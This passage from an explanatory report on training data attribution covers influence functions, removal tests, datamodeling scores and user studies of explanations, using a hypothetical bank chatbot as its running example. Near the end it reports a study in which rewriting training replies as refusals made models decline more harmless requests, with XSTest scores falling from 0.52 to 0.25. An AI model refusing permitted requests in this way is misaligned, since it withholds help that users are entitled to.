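The model could usually still give the answer without the texts that state it, even though most readers would have chosen those texts. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have combined other facts or learned from patterns of wording. For example, a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help a model predict what to call a person from Korea.

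### Comparing methods

Two methods may rank the same conversations highest only because they use the same information. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, shared words, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. They fine-tuned seven open models on five datasets each and compared the methods on 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

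One measure was how accurately one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on embeddings. These figures may overstate agreement, because two methods that reliably rank documents in opposite orders also score highly. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible.

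Agreement between two gradient methods about the bank's conversations is therefore weak evidence. Agreement between a gradient method and a word search is stronger evidence, but disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want, so the bank should choose its method before seeing any rankings.

### Removing the examples and retraining

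If a group of conversations caused the reply, a model trained without them should be less likely to give it. But removing any conversations changes a model slightly, so the developer also needs to train a model without the same number of other conversations and compare the two.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, made this comparison on a small language model learning arithmetic. They started from a saved copy that solved 17 of 200 test problems and continued training it without 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text. They repeated each version with three seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

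| Blocks left out | Problems solved out of 200, on average |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single calculations | 126 |
| Calculations written as computer code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

The worked examples were clearly necessary, but they had the same format as the test, which may explain part of their effect. Removing computer code had about the same effect as removing training examples at random, so this result is poor evidence that the code mattered.

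Removing too few examples can leave the decision unchanged even if those examples helped cause it, because similar ones remain in the training data. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) points out that influence functions split the credit among redundant examples, so a hundred examples that teach something essential can each rank below one that teaches something minor but unique.

### The linear datamodeling score

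A removal test checks one list of examples. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how well a method predicts the effects of many changes to the training data.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the output being traced, such as the gap between "ordered" and "blocked".
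3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Researchers then average the result over many outputs. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions were no better than chance. On the five removals from the bank's small classifier, the influence function would score 1 despite underestimating the effects, because the score depends only on their order.

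The test is expensive. *LoRIF* used 100 subsets, and Park and colleagues suggest training 100 to 500 models. Chance in training also lowers the score, even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation behaves almost the same way:

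measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variation due to chance divided by the variation due to the choice of subset. For an image classifier, λ was typically 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, a small language model, λ was 0.39, which raises those scores to about 0.85 and 0.96. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with a fifth to a half of the training. On GPT-2, the gradient method EK-FAC had a five-run score of 0.464, so its predictions were useful but far from precise.

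Even a method with a high score may be wrong about the bank's reply, because the score is an average over many outputs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also points out that the measure tests only sums of the scores a method gives individual examples. If either of two conversations is enough to cause a mistake, no sum of their separate scores correctly describes their joint effect.

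If a model is too large to retrain, developers can train it for one more step on the top-ranked examples and see whether the reply becomes more likely, as Chang and colleagues did for facts. *LoRIF* found that methods with higher datamodeling scores generally also did better on this test, except for one that compared internal states. However, the extra step shows only that an example can teach the reply, and the model may have learned it from other examples.

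### A controlled test of influence functions

In *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested in four steps whether influence functions find training data that researchers already know to be important.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
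3. Keep the test questions that only the first model gets right, since the removed sentences appear to have made the difference.
4. Trace the first model's answers and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contain the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To keep the computation manageable, they searched a sample of about 5 million sentences. The table gives the best result of the three gradient methods. For the grammatical patterns, the results come from the largest model.

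| Property | Example | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
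| Facts, openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best gradient method on word order in questions, but did worse on everything else.

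The results for facts are harder to interpret. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on the openly licensed text and 3.2 on Wikipedia, which left 52 and 261 facts to trace, respectively. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten for a fact named only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. TrackStar uses the same scaling, so the bank's developer should check whether very short messages dominate the ranking.

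Not all of these sentences are tracing errors. When the researchers removed a fact from the training data, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of its entities, unless that entity was very common. They didn't count those sentences as correct when scoring the rankings, so the figures for facts may be too low. The sentence "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could also help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

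The researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on the wrong one. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ only in the last word, so the subtraction largely cancels the influence of sentences that merely teach the model about boys or injuries. Tracing the right answer alone was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, but it gave similar rankings for the other two patterns and the facts. The bank knows which reply it wanted, so its developer can make the same comparison by computing one extra gradient.

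The study used small models of one design and trained each version with a single seed. It tested whether the rankings identify sentences from a group that together affected the answer, but it did not test whether removing only the ten highest-ranked sentences would change the answer.

### Theoretical objections and replies

Sindlinger and colleagues also summarise theoretical reasons to doubt influence functions, including the formula's assumption that training reached a minimum of the loss, which seldom holds for neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences by removing one random example at a time from the training data of five image networks and comparing the formula's estimates with several kinds of retraining. The correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from scratch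 ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

The estimates agreed much better, at 0.81 to 0.99, with the small correction to the finished model that EK-FAC also estimates. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response, and conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually want. Grosse and colleagues adopted this account for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it. It is a good defence of using influence functions to find suspicious examples to check, but it is less helpful if the bank wants to know what will happen when it retrains from the original model, because the formula does not estimate that.

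Another objection is that training involves chance. According to *f-INE* (2025), the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all change when the developer shuffles the training data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, address this by estimating how an example affects the whole range of outputs over many training runs, since an example can make a chatbot less consistent without changing its average behaviour. They also show that influence functions follow from this approach without the usual assumption about the shape of the loss. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and ask how that particular model would have turned out with different data. Their method suits a bank that wants to explain a past reply, but the distributional method is more useful if the bank plans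 to retrain its chatbot.

The remaining objection is that scoring examples individually misses group effects. Guu and colleagues address this by learning to simulate training runs. In the simplest version, a helpful example cuts the current loss by a proportion. If two examples each halve it, a loss of 100 falls to 50 and then to 25, so whichever comes second contributes less. In tests on fine-tuned language models, the simulator's predictions had about twice the rank correlation with the real final losses as those of earlier methods. But the simulator must be trained on a record of how the loss on the traced reply changed during training, and that record must include at least two steps on every training example. The bank's customer complained only after training had ended, so the developer would probably have to train the model again to produce this record.

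### Methods that follow the training run

TracIn adds up an example's effects at saved checkpoints. Newer methods also account for how each effect carries through the rest of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that this is necessary because a formula based only on the finished model can't separate an example's effect in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning.

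MAGIC treats the whole training run as one long calculation and works backwards through every step to find how a small change in each example's weight would affect the output. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data, MAGIC's datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model. MAGIC needs a separate backward calculation for each reply. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this computation when there are many replies to trace.

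The method can fail on long training runs. When Lee and colleagues applied it to 30,518 steps of training from scratch, the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the size of the numbers made the scores usable, but they predicted the effects of removal little better than chance, at 0.17 to 0.22. The corresponding figures for stretches of 100 steps in a larger model were 0.86 to 0.99. Rankings of individual blocks did not hold for runs with other seeds or settings, where the correlation was never above 0.09. The kinds of text that mattered most were the same across runs, which is another reason to trace the bank's conversations in groups.

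Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in this family of methods but did not test MAGIC. The most important mismatch was that the formulas were based on a simple optimiser, while developers of language models nearly always use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter and carries over part of earlier steps. The table shows how well the scores matched the real effect of leaving an example out of one training step.

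| Model and learning rate | Formula for the simple optimiser | Formula corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, lowest | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, highest | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, lowest | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, highest | 0.156 | 0.276 |

The estimates got worse with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, and with more training after the example. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining. In small image models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real error. The bank's team can ask whether the developer's method matches the optimiser that trained the chatbot, and whether anyone has tested it on a training run of similar length.

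*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source version of MAGIC. But a method that scores well elsewhere can still fail on the bank's data, so the team needs to run its own removal test.

### A removal test that an operator can commission

The bank's team can commission this test without understanding the mathematics. It should agree on the following points with the developer before anyone sees a result.

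1. **What to measure.** The staff write 100 new lost-card messages, which the developer must not use for tracing. They count how often the chatbot orders a new card without blocking the old one.
2. **How many conversations to remove.** In this example, it is 50 of the 5,000.
3. **What to compare.** The developer fine-tunes the original model on all the conversations, without the 50 that the method ranked highest, without 50 random ones of similar length, and without the 50 most similar to the customer's message.
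4. **How often to repeat it.** The developer trains all four versions with the same five seeds, which makes 20 runs. Each seed gets a fresh random selection. The remaining conversations stay in the same order, with gaps where the removed ones were.
5. **What counts as a pass.** Removing the top-ranked conversations must produce fewer mistakes than both other removals on every seed, and at least ten fewer on average.

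The random removal shows how much the results change when any 50 conversations are removed. Removing the most similar conversations shows whether tracing did better than a word search that the staff could have run themselves. The test needs several seeds because a single run can be misleading, as it could have been in BehaviorTrace. Even with five seeds, a ranking no better than random choice would beat the random removal on all five in about one test in 32.

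These results are invented. They show the number of mistakes on the 100 lost-card messages.

| Conversations removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 58 | 66 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| 50 top-ranked | 31 | 35 | 29 | 38 | 32 | 33 |
| 50 random | 60 | 61 | 63 | 57 | 64 | 61 |
| 50 most similar | 52 | 49 | 57 | 50 | 52 | 52 |

The ranking passes the test because removing the top-ranked conversations nearly halves the mistakes and leaves fewer than either comparison on every seed. The team can conclude that these 50 conversations contributed to the fault as a group, but not that each one did. The remaining 33 mistakes must have other causes or come from similar conversations still in the data.

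Now suppose the team also traces a second complaint, that the chatbot closes accounts without mentioning pending payments. These results are invented too.

| Conversations removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 47 | 38 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| 50 top-ranked | 36 | 22 | 40 | 39 | 43 | 36 |
| 50 random | 39 | 44 | 35 | 45 | 42 | 41 |
| 50 most similar | 33 | 38 | 31 | 37 | 36 | 35 |

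The team should reject this ranking, even though removing the top-ranked conversations lowered the average number of mistakes from 44 to 36. Most of that advantage comes from seed 2. Without it, the average advantage over random removal is less than one mistake, and on seeds 3 and 5 removing random conversations worked better. A developer who had run only seed 2 could have reported that tracing cut mistakes from 47 to 22.

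The training data may still have caused the decision even if a ranking fails the test. In this example, removing the most similar conversations beat random removal on every seed, so the staff could start by reading those. The cause may also be spread over several hundred conversations, in which case removing 50 would leave most of it in place. The developer can repeat the test with 200 or 500, using new test messages and a pass mark agreed in advance. Although the test removes conversations, the team may later prefer to rewrite them.

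Producing a gradient ranking requires the model's parameters, but testing a list of conversations does not. A bank that fine-tunes a closed model through a supplier's service can train it with and without the conversations that a word search finds. The bank may not be able to set the random seeds, so it would need to train each version more times. A small intent classifier retrains so quickly that the team can test each suspicious group of messages directly.

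## Presenting influential examples to non-experts

A tracing method gives the developer a list of training conversations with a score for each. For the lost-card mistake, the first line might read "conversation 2417, 0.0031". The bank's team can't tell what 0.0031 means, and it may not have time to read the top 50 conversations. Somebody has to choose a few examples and explain them in ordinary words. If they choose badly, the team may attribute the mistake to a cause that nobody has established.

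### Satisfaction, understanding and correct reliance

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people), utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal) and faithfulness (whether it matches how the model reached its output). A removal test assesses faithfulness by checking whether the traced examples mattered. User studies measure three different effects that an explanation has on its readers.

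| Outcome | How researchers usually measure it | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of clarity, helpfulness or trust | The staff say the explanation helped |
| Understanding | Predicting the model's answer to a new input | The staff can tell which new messages will trigger the mistake |
| Correct reliance | Accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | The staff change conversations that contributed to the mistake and leave the others alone |

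In most experiments on reliance, people decide whether to believe the AI, but the bank's team already knows the chatbot was wrong and has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

People can understand a model better without feeling that they do. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, recruited 200 lay people and analysed the 107 who finished and paid attention. Participants learned to predict how a model would classify people's incomes, either by reading a report containing every explanation or by picking questions from a list. Those who picked questions predicted the model's answers better afterwards, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt they understood it. The participants who improved most used explanations of what would happen if one detail changed more than others did, yet they rated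 these the least useful. The explanations covered personal details such as age and occupation, not training examples. The result supports letting the bank's team ask questions, but it doesn't show what the answers should contain.

### Do people find training examples clear?

Developers may underestimate what lay people can follow. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) studied explanations of a system's whole training dataset. Their prototype explained how the developers had collected the data, whom it described and what errors it contained. In a first round of interviews with 17 people, the two machine-learning experts worried that the public wouldn't understand some of this information.

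The second study had 27 participants. Nine had some experience of machine learning (such as a course), eight had a background in computing or engineering, and ten had neither. They read explanations for four imaginary systems, including one that recommended bail decisions. Four of the nine participants with machine-learning experience thought the explanations would better suit people with training in the field. Nobody in the other two groups raised this concern, and only one participant reported any difficulty, because English was not their first language.

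The participants also responded to the content of the explanations. Two of the four datasets had obvious faults, such as small samples and unbalanced groups. Median trust was 26.5 for the systems that used those datasets and 31 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. But five participants said that simply having an explanation made them trust a system more. The study had no group without explanations and relied on self-reports, so it didn't show that participants had interpreted the explanations correctly. In a shorter paper, *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (2021), Anik and Bunt call for objective measures alongside questionnaires.

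AIDE, a method from Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), explains single decisions and chooses examples to suit the reader's purpose. It calculates influence scores and sorts the training examples into four groups by whether they support or oppose the decision and whether they share its label. Someone who wants to understand a correct decision sees supporting examples with both labels. For an ambiguous decision, AIDE shows supporting examples with the same label and opposing examples with the other label. Someone investigating a mistake sees all four groups.

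Within each group, AIDE keeps only the examples with unusually strong influence. It then looks for the small set with the highest value of:

sum over the examples of (0.2 × strength of influence + 0.8 × similarity to the input) + 0.5 × variety of the set

The last term discourages near-copies. When Nematov and colleagues traced a spam message with an ordinary influence function, the top four results were almost the same message about a "secret admirer", with different phone numbers.

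They also planted a labelling rule in a collection of text messages, so that most short messages with a question mark were labelled "spam". AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule 88% of the time, and its opposing examples broke it 80% of the time. The figures were 52% and 74% for the ordinary influence function, but only 22% and 10% for relative influence, which plays down unusual examples. This is another reason to check the odd messages for wrong labels.

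The user study was weaker. The researchers showed pictures of dogs and fish to 33 unpaid volunteers, ranging from beginners to machine-learning experts. Of the more experienced participants, 88% said the explanation helped them understand a wrong prediction, as did 67% of the others. Everyone agreed that the contrast between groups was useful. The researchers left out other methods because participants might guess which one they were supposed to prefer, so the ratings don't show that AIDE is better than a plain list.

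*InterroLang*, a system studied by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues in 2023, comes closer to a chatbot. People used it to ask questions about three text classifiers, one of which labelled messages in everyday dialogues as statements, questions, requests or commitments. Ten students with backgrounds in computing or computational linguistics rated the answers. Six people, including four of the researchers, then used the explanations to guess the classifiers' decisions.

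| Explanation | Positive ratings for helpfulness | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A reason in ordinary language | 62.5% | 94.7% |
| Similar training examples | 45.6% | 88.5% |
| The most important words | 42.3% | 91.4% |
| A changed message meant to flip the decision | 27.0% | 85.0% |

Written reasons did best on both measures, but people usually saw several explanations before guessing, so the second column doesn't measure each one separately. A language model generated the reasons, so they could be convincing without being faithful. The "similar examples" were chosen by closeness in meaning because influence functions would have taken too much computation. Feldhus and colleagues also report that some explanations created false trust and led people to guess wrongly.

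### Can people predict the model's decisions?

*Responsibility* (Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial, 2022) tested a method that shows a single training example. During training, it records how much each example changes each of the model's weights. To explain a decision, it finds the most active weight and shows the example that changed that weight the most.

The researchers compared this with five other kinds of explanation in a study of 300 crowd workers. A classifier sorted pictures into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars, and each worker saw two kinds of explanation side by side. After five practice pictures, the workers guessed the classifier's answers for five more. The classifier was wrong on about half of the pictures, so a worker who ignored the explanations and named what they saw would have guessed right about half the time.

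Workers who saw the most similar training picture guessed correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 62.6% for Responsibility. Three methods that highlighted parts of the picture scored between 54.8% and 56.2%, and influence functions scored 50.2%.

The similar picture did well because it revealed the classifier's prediction. The researchers always took it from the predicted class, so if the classifier labelled a cat as a dog, the workers saw a dog. Khadivpour and colleagues accept that this showed people the class without helping them understand what the model had learned. Responsibility's examples also revealed the class, so its good result has the same weakness. Similarly, if the bank's staff see the lost-card message beside one labelled "replace card", they can name the chatbot's decision without learning what caused it.

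A separate test used film reviews, with a second model in place of the human judge. This model had to decide whether a classifier had labelled each review correctly, and was right 68.6% of the time without explanations. Showing it similar reviews reduced its accuracy to 62.6%, while showing it Responsibility's examples raised it to 74.7%. The task was different from the crowd workers', but the result is another reason not to treat similarity as an explanation.

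### Why similar examples persuade

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the photographs. One group saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw highlighted parts of the photograph, the two most similar training images, or those two images with highlighting.

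| What participants saw | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41% | 89% |
| Highlighted photograph | 33% | 84% |
| Two similar training images | 49% | 79% |
| Two training images with highlighting | 50% | 73% |

People who saw training images switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often, even though the images seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. Results varied widely between individuals, and no type of explanation clearly improved reliance compared with the AI's suggestion alone. Earlier findings are also mixed. Casolin and colleagues mention one study in which examples helped people spot wrong advice, and another in which examples and highlighted features had similar effects on whether people accepted advice.

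Written explanations can also mislead people by persuading them without helping them much to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience read text explanations of AI suggestions that differed from their own first choice. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% when the AI was wrong.

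A similar training example looks like a precedent, so it is persuasive whether or not it affected the reply. OLMoTrace's word-for-word matches carry the same risk. Even AIDE, which first selects examples by influence, captions its supporting pictures "It's a Dog! Because it looks like these Dogs." A reader could easily conclude that the resemblance caused the decision.

Using a language model to check the examples doesn't solve this problem. *LoRIF* used one to rate the top training example for each of 1,000 queries, but cautions that the ratings measured only relevance.

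People look at evidence if they can reach it easily. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge factual claims and an AI's verdicts on them. They consistently used the underlying evidence, but opened it less often when they had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed inadequate. They also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had hidden the sources' names. The bank's team should likewise be able to open the conversations behind a summary and see where they came from.

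Most of these experiments used pictures or tables of personal details, and their results may not carry over to dialogue. People can compare two birds at a glance, but they have to read a conversation, and the bank's mistake involves a step the clerk left out. The bank's staff also know the correct procedure, while the people identifying birds were not experts. None of these studies traced a language model's reply to its training examples and tested whether this helped the people running the chatbot make better repairs.

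### Choosing what to show

No study described here compared different numbers of examples. Khadivpour and colleagues showed one, and Casolin and colleagues showed two. For the bank, three supporting conversations and one or two opposing ones would be a reasonable start, with the full list one click away. Variety matters more than the exact number, because the team would learn little more from five near-copies than from one.

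The developer can choose varied examples by scoring whole sets. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) measure how much less certain a model becomes about an answer when they remove a set of examples. A near-copy of an example already in the set adds little to the score, so the method favours examples that contribute something different.

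If the evidence concerns a group, the explanation should describe the group before giving examples. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) tested this with a model that detects fake reviews. Some people who saw only the words that influenced the detector's predictions invented reasons for them that didn't reflect how it worked. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, people compared the detector's reasoning with their own and relied on its predictions more selectively.

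Such descriptions are still guesses, so the developer should count how often they hold. Suppose somebody describes the bank's top 50 conversations as "the clerk does what the customer asks and skips a security step". The staff can check how many of the 50 fit, and how many of 50 random conversations about cards do. If the numbers are similar, the description doesn't distinguish the top 50 from other conversations about cards.

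Opposing examples help the team see how a good conversation differs from a bad one. In one of AIDE's cases, a classifier mistook a fish for a dog. The supporting dog pictures contained people, while the contrasting fish pictures did not, which suggested that the classifier treated people as a sign of dogs. Nematov and colleagues then found other pictures of fish with people that the classifier had misclassified.

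But showing people a contrast doesn't stop them from following wrong advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw the AI's choice compared with an alternative followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a one-sided explanation.

Influence scores are best left out of the summary. They have no everyday unit, and a percentage looks like a probability or a share of the blame. The team learns more from a phrase such as "pushed the chatbot towards ordering a card" than from a score. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computing students used several displays explaining a language model. Even the novices averaged 95% on comprehension questions, but the students rated a heatmap of scores lowest for ease of use. The developer should still keep the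 scores for anyone who wants to check the ranking.

Training conversations can also expose customers' personal data. AIDE's published examples come from a public collection of text messages and include phone numbers and private remarks. Before the team sees a conversation, the bank should replace names, card numbers and addresses with labels such as "[name]". It should also check for unusual details that could identify someone, such as a theft at a named event. The developer should make these changes only in the displayed copy, because altering the training text would change what the method is tracing. Showing a summary instead would hide more personal data, but someone needs to check that it hasn't left out the important step.

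Finally, the explanation should indicate how certain it is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that non-experts want to know whether an explanation is correct and to ask questions of their own. A warning that influence scores are approximate doesn't tell the team whether the explanation is correct. For that, they need to know whether anyone retrained the chatbot without these conversations, what happened if so, and whether the result applies to each conversation or only to the group.

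### Two explanations of the lost-card mistake

Here is a misleading explanation of the bank's mistake:

> The chatbot ordered a new card because it learned from a conversation in which a customer wrote, "I've lost my card, can you send me a new one?" and the clerk replied, "Of course! I've ordered a new card for you." The conversation's influence is 97%. Deleting it will fix the problem.

A better version uses the invented results of the earlier removal test, along with some new invented details:

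> The chatbot ordered a new card for a customer who had lost one, but did not block the old card. We found 50 training conversations, out of 5,000, that together contributed to this mistake. When we trained the chatbot without them, it made the mistake on 33 of 100 test messages on average, down from 62. Removing 50 random conversations left the figure at 61. In 38 of the 50 conversations, the clerk did what the customer asked and skipped a security step, compared with 9 of the 50 random ones. Here are three examples, without personal details. In the first, a customer reports a lost card, and the clerk orders a new one without mentioning blocking the old one. In the second, a customer asks for a card at a new address, and the clerk sends it without checking the customer's identity. In the third, a customer asks for a higher spending limit, and the clerk raises it without the usual security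 question. Other conversations pushed the chatbot towards blocking the card. In one of these, a customer asks for a new card after a theft, and the clerk blocks the old card first. We tested the 50 conversations together, so we do not know how much each one mattered. Some mistakes remain, and we have not found their cause. Did the clerks in the first three examples follow the bank's rules? You can open all 50 conversations here.

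The staff might well prefer the first version because it is shorter and its example looks just like the customer's request. But the developer found that example conversation by searching for similar wording, and the "97%" is a similarity score with a misleading name. Nobody tested whether removing the conversation would change the reply. In the earlier test, removing the 50 most similar conversations reduced the mistakes only from 62 to 52, so removing one would probably achieve very little.

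The second version gives the test result and states that it applies to the group. Two of its examples aren't about lost cards, so they are less obvious as causes, but they show the team a wider habit of skipping security steps. It also includes a question for the staff about the bank's rules, which they know better than the developer does. The developer could still mislead them by picking the three conversations that make the best story, so agreeing on a rule in advance is safer, such as showing the highest-ranked conversation from each of three subjects.

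The bank can also test whether its staff rely on the explanation correctly. The developer writes a second explanation in the same format about the 50 random conversations and reports their true result of 61 mistakes. Half the staff read one explanation and half read the other, and each person marks the conversations they would change to fix the lost-card mistake. If both groups mark about the same number, the staff are trusting the examples regardless of the evidence, and the developer should rewrite the explanation before anyone changes the data.

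## Repairing the training data and monitoring the deployed chatbot

Once the bank's staff confirm that the clerks in the traced conversations broke the bank's rules, the team can relabel, delete or rewrite those conversations, or add new examples. These repairs differ in strength, and any of them can spoil replies that were right before.

### Relabelling, deleting and adding

The differences are easy to see in the five-message classifier. The table gives the probability of "replace card" for two customers' messages after each repair and retraining. This probability should be low for the first customer, who has lost a card, and high for the second, who only wants a new one.

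| Repair | "I lost my card, can you send a new one?" | "I need a new card" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Delete the mislabelled message | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Leave it, and add one copy with the right label | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Relabel it | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Relabel it, and add ten copies | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Relabel it, and add ten copies and ten ordinary replacement requests | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Relabelling the message moves the first customer's score exactly twice as far as deleting it, because relabelling removes the push towards "replace card" and adds an equal push the other way. Adding one correctly labelled copy has the same effect as deletion, since the two labels cancel out. If the team can find the wrong label, it should correct the label. Deletion suits messages that nobody can label with confidence, and new messages help most where the data have a gap.

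The fifth row shows how fixing one intent can break another. The chatbot now classifies the first customer's message as "block card" by a safe margin, but eleven messages link the word "new" to blocking. So when the second customer asks for a new card, the chatbot blocks a card that still works. Adding ordinary replacement requests at the same time prevents this.

### Rewriting the reply

A language model's fine-tuning data pairs the customer's message with a clerk's reply instead of the label a classifier would use, so the closest thing to relabelling is to keep the message and rewrite the reply. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this repair with deletion on the same examples in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

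The researchers wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behaviour, and selected the 1,600 that most supported it and the 1,600 that most opposed it. In one opposing example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply compared them anyway. For each group, they retrained the model separately after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing each reply with one of 80 stock refusals. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model declined.

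| Model | Original data | 1,600 random replies rewritten | Most supportive rewritten | Most opposing rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect, and sometimes moved the behaviour the wrong way. Using 800 or 3,200 examples didn't help either. Rewriting generally had more effect when the researchers changed more examples. The random column is a control, because rewriting any 1,600 replies as refusals could teach a model to refuse. Rewriting the traced examples taught it more. On the smallest model, rewriting examples chosen with influence functions also worked better than rewriting those chosen with TRAK or gradient similarity.

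In the hypothetical removal test for the bank, deleting 50 conversations nearly halved the mistakes. These results suggest that a real deletion could reduce mistakes by much less, even if the tracing had found the right conversations. If a ranking fails a removal test, the developer could therefore try rewriting the same conversations before ruling them out, and compare the effect with that of rewriting an equal number of randomly chosen conversations.

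Rewriting also had side effects. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the opposing examples for OLMo2-7B, the model declined more questions that it should have answered. The share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 68%, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. The side effect was larger in a second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests. Rewriting the supportive examples raised the score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered the score on XSTest from 0.52 to 0.25. XSTest checks whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

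In each of the bank's faulty conversations, the clerk should say that the old card is now blocked and then order the new one, which is a more specific repair than a stock refusal. The staff can write these replies, and should vary the wording so that the chatbot doesn't learn to repeat one fixed sentence. The developer should keep the originals, because a rewritten conversation is no longer a record of what a clerk said.

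### Writing new examples

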